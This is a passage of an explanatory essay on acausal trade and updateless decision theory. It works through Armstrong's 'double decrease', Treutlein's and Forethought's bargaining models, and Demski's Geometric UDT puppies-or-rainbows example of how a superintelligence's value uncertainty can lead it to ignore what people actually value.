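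Now suppose that each agent, if it exists, thinks the other exists with probability p. The two reason alike, so an agent that gives x can expect the other, if it exists, to give x too. Its expected gain is therefore px − x²/2, which is highest at x = p. The agent then loses p²/2 by giving and expects to receive p², for a net gain of p²/2.

| Probability of a partner | Each gives | Cost | Expected benefit | Net gain |
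|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving p divides the gain by four. The agent is half as likely to have a partner, and any partner gives half as much because the partner has the same doubts. Armstrong called this the "double decrease". Doubts about whether the partner will defect or insist on different terms have the same effect.

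Having fewer partners is less damaging if the agent is sure that the remaining ones exist. With ten certain partners, each of whom it can help separately on the same terms, an agent gains 10 × 0.5 = 5. With five, it gains 2.5. The loss is more than proportional if one action can help several partners at once. Having many possible partners can also make up for a low probability that each one exists. A hundred possible partners with a probability of 0.1 each give a gain of 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, the same as one certain partner, although on average ten of them exist.

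### How fast the gains fall

Treutlein found a similar effect in a model of a very large universe where each agent has one of two sets of values and can spend resources on either set. The two types are equally common under the prior, but each agent thinks that others are more likely than not to share its values. The agents choose the Nash bargaining solution.

If utility is the square root of the resources spent, gains from trade fall roughly with the square of an agent's belief in the other type. They fall more slowly if utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount. Treutlein's formulas give these gains, as a percentage of what an agent could expect without trade:

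| Probability that another agent has the other values | Square root | Logarithmic, 100 units each | Logarithmic, a billion units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 11% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

In the last column, halving the probability from 20% to 10% slightly more than halves the gain. At 10%, each agent spends a tenth of its billion units on the other set of values. This lowers the utility it produces for its own values by about 0.5% and produces about 89% as much utility for the other values as spending the whole billion would. With square-root utility, giving is much less efficient, and each agent spends only about 1.2% of its resources on the other type. Treutlein connects the logarithmic case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where securing some deal matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of it.

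The gains fall because each type thinks agents like itself are more common. In another of Treutlein's square-root examples, both types agree that three-quarters of agents have the first set of values and a quarter have the second. If the bargain gives each type influence in proportion to its numbers, the first type gains about 23% and the second about 56%. If each type instead thinks that three-quarters of agents are like itself, both gain only about 5%.

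### Three versions of the deal

How much an agent should give also depends on whose utility the deal counts. *Acausal trade*, Armstrong's 2017 series of posts, describes three versions. Let q₁₂ be the probability that both agents exist.

In the first version, a disembodied representative of each utility function negotiates before the universe begins, when nobody knows which agents will exist. If the representatives agreed to maximise u₁ + u₂, an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of existing would count as much as one certain to exist, but would suddenly count for nothing if its chance fell to zero. Armstrong therefore prefers to weight each utility by the agent's probability of existing, which gives q₁u₁ + q₂u₂. Agent 1 then keeps giving until a further unit for agent 2 would mean giving up q₂/q₁ units of its own utility. If the two are equally likely to exist, this limit is 1 for both,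 however unlikely they are, so there is no double decrease.

The second version counts an agent's utility only if that agent exists. Let Iᵢ be 1 if agent i ever exists and 0 otherwise. The agents maximise I₁u₁ + I₂u₂. Agent 1 knows that it exists, so it counts its own utility in full and multiplies agent 2's by q₁₂/q₁, the probability that agent 2 exists too. Agent 1 gives until its marginal cost reaches this probability. If the agents' chances of existing are independent, q₁₂/q₁ equals q₂, which brings back the double decrease. Neither agent gives anything if the two can never both exist, and each gives 1 if they always exist together.

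Armstrong also considers maximising q₁I₁u₁ + q₂I₂u₂, which favours the agents most likely to exist. Agent 1's limit is then q₂q₁₂/q₁².

| What the agents maximise | Agent 1's limit | Limit if q₁ = q₂ = 0.4 and existence is independent |
|---|---|---|
| q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ | q₂/q₁ | 1 |
| I₁u₁ + I₂u₂ | q₁₂/q₁ | 0.4 |
| q₁I₁u₁ + q₂I₂u₂ | q₂q₁₂/q₁² | 0.4 |

In the third version, an agent joins only if it expects to gain, given who its partners are likely to be. The disagreement point is no trade. Armstrong points out that this makes any double decrease worse, because agents who would have followed a common sum at a loss now drop out.

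If the agents are not equally likely to exist, the less likely one may do better by dropping out. Suppose agent 1 exists with probability 0.8 and agent 2, independently, with probability 0.2. If they maximise I₁u₁ + I₂u₂, agent 1 gives 0.2 and agent 2 gives 0.8. Agent 1 loses 0.02 by giving and expects to receive 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Agent 2 also expects to receive 0.16, but it loses 0.32 by giving. When giving reduces utility in this way, any agent less than half as likely to exist as its partner is worse off under the deal.

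The two could still make a deal with different weights. If they weight u₂ 1.6 times as heavily as u₁, agent 1 gives 0.32 and agent 2 gives 0.5. Agent 1 then expects to gain about 0.05 and agent 2 about 0.13.

The first version is even worse for the rarer agent. Agent 2 would have to give 4 and lose 8 units of utility, while agent 1 would give only 0.25. Even before anyone exists, agent 2's representative would expect a net utility of 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 8 = −1.4. So some weighted sums are not acceptable to everyone, even when the deal is negotiated without knowing who will exist.

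### What an agent learns by existing

When the odds are equal, both representatives gain from the first version, but the agents themselves may not. Suppose each agent exists with probability 0.4, independently of the other, and compare three policies:

| Each existing agent gives | Expected gain before anyone exists | Expected gain for an agent that exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.128 | 0.08 |
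| 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The middle column assumes that an agent's utility counts even in worlds where the agent does not exist, as it might for someone who wants forests to survive. From the prior, agent 1's utility has a 0.4 chance of rising by 1 through agent 2's gift and a 0.4 chance of falling by 0.5 through agent 1's own gift, so the deal's expected value is 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Much of this value comes from worlds where only agent 2 exists. Once agent 1 finds that it exists, it can rule those worlds out, and the deal's expected value falls to 0.4 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.1.

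If utilities count only in worlds where their owners exist, learning that it exists doesn't change an agent's best policy, because it had nothing at stake in the worlds this rules out. Its expected gain from any policy under the prior is 0.4 times its expected gain given that it exists, so giving 0.4 is best from both points of view. An updateless agent and an ordinary one would therefore give the same amount.

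The conflict is sharpest when the agents cannot both exist. Suppose a fair coin decides which one exists, and they have agreed to maximise q₁u₁ + q₂u₂. Whichever agent exists raises the other's utility function by 1 and lowers its own by 0.5, although it knows the other does not exist. From the prior, the deal raises the expected value of each utility function by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, and an updateless agent honours the deal for the same reason it pays the predictor $100 on tails.

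### Insurance that arrives too late

Armstrong (2017), in another *Acausal trade* post, argued that an existing agent has no reason to make this gift. He accepted that agents should usually become updateless early. An agent that expects to face counterfactual mugging profits by committing, before the coin lands, to pay. But an agent that first thinks about the problem when it hears that the coin came up tails has missed that chance. Armstrong saw no profit in undoing its good luck by paying now, which would only cost it $100.

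Armstrong made the same point with arithmetic. Suppose the predictor's demand depends on whether 17 × 19 = 323 instead of on a coin toss. The agent may briefly be unsure of the answer, and could commit at that point to paying regardless of the answer. He thought it should do the multiplication instead.

An agent can insure itself against losing a coin toss, but not against never existing, because it already exists by the time it can make a deal. Armstrong imagined being told that you had a 50% chance of being born as someone else, with values you find stupid. Once you exist, a deal with the person you might have been can only make you worse off.

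Identical programs that combine their goals at startup are in a different position, because each knows that it exists and could turn out to have either goal.

Armstrong allowed some exceptions. If someone simulated both agents before creating them, the simulations could gain from making a deal. The real agents would still gain nothing by agreeing, but an agent that could not tell whether it was real or simulated might. Agreeing could also be beneficial if a large network of agents had committed itself to such deals and enforced them. And if every possible world is real, and we care about worlds where we never existed, a deal with their inhabitants is ordinary acausal trade, because the partner exists in another world.

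The exception for simulations may also cover other kinds of prediction. Someone can often work out what an agent will decide without running a full copy of it, for example by reasoning about how agents of that kind make decisions. If such a prediction counts as much as a simulation, an agent's way of deciding can affect events before the agent exists, and a deal doesn't have to wait until it does. Armstrong had once argued that simulation and other methods of prediction should be treated alike, but by 2017 he thought this was wrong. Even if they are treated alike, somebody has to make the prediction and act on it. Nobody does so in the coin-toss example, so the only reason for the gift is the prior.

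Armstrong's argument is convincing for an agent that considers only what it can still gain. It shows that self-interest gives an existing agent no reason to start following its prior for the sake of partners who never existed. But the gift is worth making by the standard of an agent that already follows its prior, and the argument does not show that this agent is making a mistake.

### Whether agents ever start out equally ignorant

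Keeping a deal from the prior also requires a prior from which the agents would have made the same deal. Lukas Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubted that one exists for agents in distant parts of the universe. He began with two brothers who share a pizza, one hungrier than the other. Before knowing who would be hungrier, they would have agreed to give the hungrier brother the larger share. Updateless brothers would therefore divide the pizza this way now, much as the agent left with no cake keeps to its agreement.

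The brothers can imagine a time when either could have turned out to be the hungry one. People with different values have no such time to return to, because even someone who has thought little about the matter has a rough idea of whether their values are common or easy to promote. If they commit to being updateless because they expect to be on the winning side, their choice is no evidence that agents with worse prospects will commit too. Small asymmetries can therefore break the similarity of reasoning that makes cooperation without contact possible.

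If the agent with a 0.2 chance of existing suspects that it is the rarer of the two, it knows that q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ would be a bad deal for it even from the prior. Its partner, who suspects the opposite, may find the same sum attractive. To remove this asymmetry, they would have to use a prior that leaves out even what they know about how common each set of values is. Gloor called this an extreme view and admitted that he did not understand how such a prior would work.

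Gloor also doubted that people could go through with such a deal after finding out they had lost. He was more open to a conditional commitment, in which a person promises that if they later conclude it would have been rational to commit earlier, they will act as if they had.

The LessWrong discussion *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that one person at different times, or in different possible situations, is already largely coordinated. Choosing a policy updatelessly makes the most of this coordination, but it does not create coordination between agents who had never thought about each other.

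Updatelessness can make conflict more likely. Suppose two agents can each be aggressive or yield. If both yield, they get 2 each. If only one is aggressive, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both are aggressive, they get −5 each. Neither takes its own choice as evidence of the other's, and each starts out 90% sure that the other will yield. Each therefore expects 2.2 from aggression (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5) and 1.9 from yielding (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1). If both commit to aggression on the basis of their priors, both get −5.

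An agent could avoid the clash by waiting to see what the other does. But if the other can predict this, it will commit to aggression first and leave the waiting agent with 1. So each has a reason to commit before it has learned much, or even thought much. The less it knows when it commits, the more likely its prior is to be badly wrong.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that it never requires ignorance, because an agent can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This answers the worry that information is harmful in itself, but the agent still has to decide which earlier self to follow. In the example, the self that was 90% sure wanted aggression. A later self that knew more about the other agent might have chosen differently, but would have had less chance to commit first. It is not obvious when an agent knows enough to stop updating, and two agents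 who stop at different points may make incompatible commitments.

### A deal before a power struggle is settled

The timing problem is easier to handle when the parties already exist but do not yet know which of them will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) analyses such deals. In its main example, rapid progress in AI will give either the United States or China a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so each side values every tenfold increase equally.

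At even odds and with no deal, each side expects a utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as it would get from a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree to share equally, each gets 5,000 units whichever side pulls ahead.

Such an agreement is a compromise utility function in the sense used so far. With logarithmic utilities, a weighted sum is highest when each side's share of the resources equals its share of the weight. Equal weights therefore mean an even split, and both sides know this before they know who will win. The odds determine which weights they would accept:

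| US chance of winning | US needs at least | China needs at least | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | about 6,000 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | about 3,700 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | about 880 |

Both sides accept equal weights if the US's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, a deal is still possible, but the likely winner needs more weight. Once the outcome is certain, the winner has nothing to gain from any deal.

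Forethought also shows that the surplus, the amount left to divide, is expected to shrink whatever the current odds. Suppose the US chance is 80% and the surplus is about 8,400 units. News will soon move that chance to 95% or 65%, with equal probability. The surplus will then fall to about 3,700 or rise to about 9,600. Because the possible fall is larger than the possible rise, the average is only about 6,600.

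If the two sides would split the surplus evenly whenever they signed, the stronger side, rather than the weaker, benefits from waiting. In this example, the US gets about 5,800 units if they sign now and about 8,200 or 5,200 if they wait. China gets about 4,200 now and about 1,800 or 4,800 later. China can give the US a reason to sign now by offering better terms. If it offered the US 6,600 units today and kept 3,400, both would prefer that to waiting.

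These gains are possible even when both sides agree on the odds, unlike the gains from Ann and Bill's bet on the oil price, and they don't require both sides to be risk-averse. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben agree that there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct. If it is, Ava thinks resources will do 100 times as much good. Ben values them equally either way. Each starts with 50 units whether or not the theory is correct. Ben agrees to give Ava his 50 units if it is correct, in exchange for 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected utility rises from 50 to 50.4, and hers rises from 545 to about 1,040. Once they knew whether the theory was correct, one of them would have no reason to trade.

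Unlike agents who might never have existed, the powers can sign an agreement before one of them wins, but the winner will still be tempted to break it. An updateless winner would keep it because it was worth signing under the prior. Forethought suggests safeguards that do not rely on the winner being updateless. The two sides could grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to defect safely. They could also have AI systems enforce the agreement, even against their own side, or build a joint force to uphold it. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but a side might develop the decisive technology in secret, and leaders might not trust untried methods.

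Forethought mainly worries that people will make early deals before they are wise enough. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s, most sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought therefore considers limits, such as letting people stake only 10% of their future resources. It also suggests that courts or AI arbitrators could cancel a deal if one party had clearly misjudged it given what was knowable at the time.

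An arbitrator deciding whether to release a party from a deal would have to separate mistakes from bad luck. A power that signed at even odds and then won the race has learned only how the gamble turned out, and releasing it would remove the reason for signing. A power that misunderstood what the resources were worth has a better case for release. An updateless agent must make the same distinction to keep its promises without being bound by every error in its prior. But the party that loses by the deal can often present bad luck as a mistake, and agents who cannot communicate have no arbitrator to judge that claim.

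## Puppies or rainbows: when values reach across possible worlds

An updateless agent can be unsure of its own goals as well as of the facts. In *Geometric UDT*, Abram Demski (2025) describes a machine superintelligence whose makers value either puppies or rainbows but cannot tell which, and think the two are equally likely. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine will have observed enough about people to know the answer.

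A machine that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, can still respond to what people value, even though learning their values seems to require updating on evidence. Its policy covers every possible observation, so it can plan to make whichever thing people turn out to value. It will do so only if that plan is best according to its prior.

We can treat the choice of policy as a compromise between two hypotheses about what people value. Each hypothesis has a utility function, which we weight by the hypothesis's prior probability of 0.5. Unlike an agent, a hypothesis cannot refuse a deal, but the makers hold one of the two sets of values, so they have a stake in how well a policy does under each.

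### Values that cover only one world

In rainbow-world people value rainbows, and in puppy-world they value puppies. Suppose first that only what the machine makes in the actual world counts. In rainbow-world, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe full of puppies is worth 0. In puppy-world, a universe full of rainbows is worth 0 and a universe full of puppies is worth only 90, because puppies are harder to make.

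| Policy | In rainbow-world | In puppy-world | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make what people do not value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless machine makes what people in its world value, just as a machine that updated would. This policy achieves the highest possible utility under each hypothesis, so it is best under any positive weights. Even if rainbows were worth a million in rainbow-world, the machine would still make puppies in puppy-world, because nothing that happens in puppy-world counts under the rainbow hypothesis.

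### Values that cover both worlds

Now suppose that people who value rainbows want them in puppy-world exactly as much as in rainbow-world, and that people who value puppies also want them in both. Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbors", a name that came from Diffractor. What the machine would make in each world now counts under both hypotheses:

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected value |
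|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make what people do not value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The machine makes rainbows whatever it observes. If people value puppies, it will discover this within three seconds but still fill the universe with rainbows. The probabilities and the evidence are the same as before, but the utility functions for both hypotheses now count in each world, where they favour different outcomes.

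This can happen even if the values reach across worlds at less than full strength. Suppose rainbows or puppies in the other world are worth a fraction n of what they would be worth in an agent's own world. In puppy-world, making rainbows then adds 0.5 × 100n to the expected value and making puppies adds 0.5 × 90, so the machine makes rainbows there if n is above 0.9. If rainbows were worth 1,000 instead of 100, any n above 0.09 would be enough.

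### Why 100 against 90 decides everything

When values cover both worlds, the machine always makes rainbows only because they score 100 and puppies score 90. The highest possible score is 200 under the rainbow hypothesis and 180 under the puppy hypothesis. If we normalise both by range, every policy in the second table has an expected value of 0.5, so the sum gives the machine no reason to prefer any of them. But in the first table, making what people value is still best after normalisation.

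A small change would break the tie. If puppies scored 101 and rainbows 100, the machine would always make puppies, whatever the evidence. It would do the same with the original scores if the prior probability of the puppy hypothesis were above 10/19, or about 53%.

The outcomes (200, 0), (100, 90) and (0, 180) lie on a straight line, so maximising the sum selects one end of it, as it did when Erin got everything that Carol owned. Diminishing returns would make the result less extreme. Suppose that devoting a share y of a world's resources to rainbows yields 100√y under the rainbow hypothesis, and devoting the same share to puppies yields 90√y under the puppy hypothesis. The machine would then devote about 55% of each world's resources to rainbows. This is worth about 149 if people value rainbows and 120 if they value puppies, compared with the 100 or 90 they would get if the machine made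 only what they value. But the evidence still has no effect, since the split is the same in both worlds.

### How a value can depend on a world that is not actual

Demski models uncertainty about values as a single utility function that first checks what people value and then scores the actual world for puppies or rainbows. Even if puppy-world is the actual world, rainbow-world could affect the score, because some facts about the actual world concern other possible worlds. For example, somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and the puppies in the simulation could count towards the score. If mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics also contains a description of both worlds, or at least a good approximation. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and someone who cares about its patterns even when nobody is running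 it already has values of this kind.

Beliefs can have the same effect as values. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a prior that assigns a 50% chance to a world of lizards who admire agents that update. The lizards will richly reward an agent whose policy is to update everywhere else. An updateless agent with this prior would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging on Earth, even after learning that it lives on Earth and that these lizards don't exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about its surroundings, but such a prior is likely to include strange possibilities like this one.

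People disagree about whether values that reach across worlds make sense. In the comments on Demski's *Complete Class* (2018), cousin_it imagined someone who learns from Zeus that cows have feelings and concludes that eating them would be wrong even if Zeus had said they had none. cousin_it thought this irrational. Diffractor replied that someone looking at a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided torture was good could reasonably hope that a cosmic ray would reverse an inhabitant's goals.

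cousin_it then gave a more ordinary reading of the cow example. If the informant is a computer that might malfunction, its report is evidence that cows have feelings, and they would still have them if it had malfunctioned and denied it. This requires only imperfect evidence and values that cover one world. Diffractor's example does not fit this reading, because the observer already knows what the inhabitants have decided and still objects.

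In the same discussion, Demski suggested that concern for other worlds might act like probability, so that caring more about them means caring less about one's own. This would limit the influence of a single nosy hypothesis. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis has 100 units of value to divide between the two worlds, while the puppy hypothesis keeps all 90 of its units in puppy-world. The machine makes rainbows in puppy-world only if the rainbow hypothesis places more than 90 of its units there. But if both hypotheses divide their units evenly, rainbows beat puppies by 50 to 45 in each world, and the machine again makes only rainbows.

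### Maximising the product of gains

The makers could avoid the problem by giving nosy hypotheses zero probability. Similarly, a commenter on the 2025 post suggested building a machine that wants its own output to match what people value, instead of wanting this everywhere. Demski objects to excluding nosy hypotheses because human values may well be nosy. Another commenter disliked Demski's term for the alternative, "nice neighbors", because such neighbours would not care if everyone around them were being tortured.

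*Geometric UDT* instead applies the Nash bargaining solution to the hypotheses. The disagreement point is the policy π₀ that an agent would follow if it updated on what it observed. The machine chooses the policy π with the highest product, over all hypotheses Hᵢ, of the gains

E[u | Hᵢ, π] − E[u | Hᵢ, π₀],

where E[u | Hᵢ, π] is the utility to expect from π if Hᵢ is true. Demski chose the Nash solution mostly out of habit and is open to others. The updating agent could maximise expected utility using its latest probabilities, or it could pick a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities and act on it. Either way, a hypothesis gains control as it becomes more probable.

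The proposal belongs to a line of work that aims to let an updateless agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The LessWrong topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* dates this work from 2023. Demski's 2024 post had already shown the effect of maximising a product in a repeated counterfactual mugging. An agent with $500 meets the predictor five times, with the usual $100 payment on tails and $10,000 reward on heads, but a single coin toss decides every meeting. To maximise expected money, the agent should pay all five times, which would leave it with nothing on tails. To maximise the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails, it should pay twice, which gives $20,500 × $300, or 6.15 million, compared with 6.1 million for paying three times.

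That calculation assumes a disagreement point of $0 in both cases. An agent that updated would never pay on tails, so with the 2025 disagreement point it would keep its $500. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, any payment lowers the tails hypothesis's utility, and the machine should pay nothing. If the coin toss is an uncertain event within a single hypothesis, paying raises that hypothesis's expected utility, and the machine should pay. How the makers divide the prior into hypotheses therefore determines where the machine remains updateless.

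### What the product rule does for puppies and rainbows

When values cover both worlds, a machine that updated would make what people value, which gives 100 units of value under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. No policy is better under both. With linear payoffs, each extra unit under the rainbow hypothesis means 0.9 fewer units under the puppy hypothesis. The product rule therefore only prevents the machine from producing less value than updating would under either hypothesis, and doesn't lead it to produce more under either.

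The rule also doesn't ensure that people get what they value in the actual world. Making what they don't value gives the same 100 and 90, and so the same product. If people cared slightly less about other possible worlds than about their own, making what they value would be better under both hypotheses, and there would be no tie.

Trade could also lead the machine to make what the people in its world do not value. Suppose that rainbows were twice as easy to make in puppy-world as in rainbow-world, and puppies twice as easy to make in rainbow-world as in puppy-world. Making what people do not value would then give 200 and 180, and the product rule would choose it. People who valued puppies would get rainbows, and their only compensation would be the puppies that the machine would have made in a world that does not exist.

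The rule does better with the diminishing returns described earlier. It divides each world evenly, which gives about 141 under the rainbow hypothesis and 127 under the puppy hypothesis. Both figures are about 41% above the disagreement point. The choice of units doesn't affect this result, so rainbows get no extra resources for scoring 100 instead of 90.

Demski also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, which makes the result depend less on how the makers divide the prior. If they split the puppy hypothesis into two identical hypotheses with a probability of 0.25 each, rainbows' share of each world stays at 50%. Without the powers, the puppies' gain would count twice, and rainbows' share would fall to about 42%. Changing the units multiplies the product for every policy by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy has the highest product.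 This answers a commenter's worry that improbable hypotheses would get more weight whenever the gains were below 1.

### A prior that fits the bargain

The product rule normally selects a Pareto-optimal policy, and every such policy maximises expected utility under some prior. *Complete Class* proves the second claim for finite numbers of worlds and actions by reusing the weighted-sum argument, with possible worlds in place of agents and probabilities in place of weights. The prior may assign some worlds a probability of zero.

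In the puppies and rainbows example, this prior gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, and the puppy hypothesis 10/19. Demski calls it the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior of 50% each. With linear payoffs, all four policies have an expected value of about 94.7 under the fair prior, so making what people value is tied for best with the other three. With diminishing returns, the same prior makes the even division the only best policy.

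jessicata, a commenter on *Complete Class*, pointed out that a Nash outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, but that the sum only justifies the outcome after the fact and is not how the bargainers reach it. The machine likewise has to solve the bargaining problem before it can identify the fair prior. It then acts as if it assigned the two hypotheses probabilities that nobody believes.

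### The case for always making rainbows

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that always making rainbows is correct if we take the example literally. If neither hypothesis distinguishes between the two worlds, there is no point in finding out which world is actual, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter thought the result seems wrong because people want to follow some good process for working out what to value, rather than having a 50% belief in each of two fixed sets of values. On this view, a correctly built machine would follow that process too.

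Demski agreed that the machine should make rainbows if "50% rainbows and 50% puppies" is the best description of what people want. But the percentages might instead describe people's uncertainty about true values that they cannot yet state. It would then be best to satisfy those values, and Demski argued that the product rule comes close to this if the machine learns values well. The commenter answered that this reading doesn't help if people's true values also cover both worlds equally.

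Demski compared the argument to statistical methods whose guarantees hold whatever the true frequency in a population is. On this view, people should prefer a policy that they know is better by their true values, even if another policy has a higher expected value given their uncertainty.

In this example, however, no policy is known to be better in that way. Compared with always making rainbows, the product rule raises the result from 0 to 90 if people value puppies but lowers it from 200 to 100 if they value rainbows. The guarantee holds only in comparison with a machine that updates, and here the product rule does no better than that machine. Someone who wants to avoid the worst case has a reason to prefer 100 and 90 to 200 and 0. Demski mentioned that uncertainty without definite probabilities might justify such caution, but had not been relying on that argument. Someone who accepts both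 the 50% probabilities and the scores has no such reason, and the commenter's conclusion follows.

### Hypotheses that cannot gain

The product rule needs a further condition because, as another commenter noticed, two losses multiply to give a positive number. When values cover only one world, making what people do not value means a loss of 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and 90 for the puppy hypothesis. The product is 9,000, compared with 0 for making what people value, so the formula alone selects the worst policy in the table. The usual Nash solution avoids this by considering only policies that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

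Demski acknowledges a more serious problem with hypotheses that are exact opposites. Suppose there are also two hypotheses about clouds, one that people love them and one that people hate them, wherever the clouds are, and that each is the exact negative of the other. With diminishing returns, dividing rainbow-world and puppy-world evenly still brings gains of about 41 and 37 under the original hypotheses. But one cloud hypothesis can gain only if the other loses, so if neither loses, both gain 0. The product of the gains is then 41 × 37 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as at the disagreement point, so the rule gives the machine no reason to make the improvement. Demski agreed with a commenter that a single pair of opposites is enough to cause this.

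A weighted sum avoids this problem. If the two cloud hypotheses are equally probable, their utilities cancel, and the machine can ignore clouds and divide its resources between rainbows and puppies.

A single hypothesis that cannot gain makes the product zero. If a hypothesis covers only its own world, a machine that updates may already give it everything it could get there. One fix would be to leave such hypotheses out of the product while still forbidding policies that make them worse off. This would help less with nearly opposite hypotheses, since doubling any gain doubles the product, whether the gain is 0.001 or 41.

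The repair fails completely if the prior is so broad that it contains the exact negative of every utility function in it. Demski expects such priors to be common with machine learning. Every change that helps one hypothesis then hurts another, so every policy is Pareto optimal. Demski suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values. The machine's makers would have to decide which hypotheses to exclude before the machine had learned what people value.
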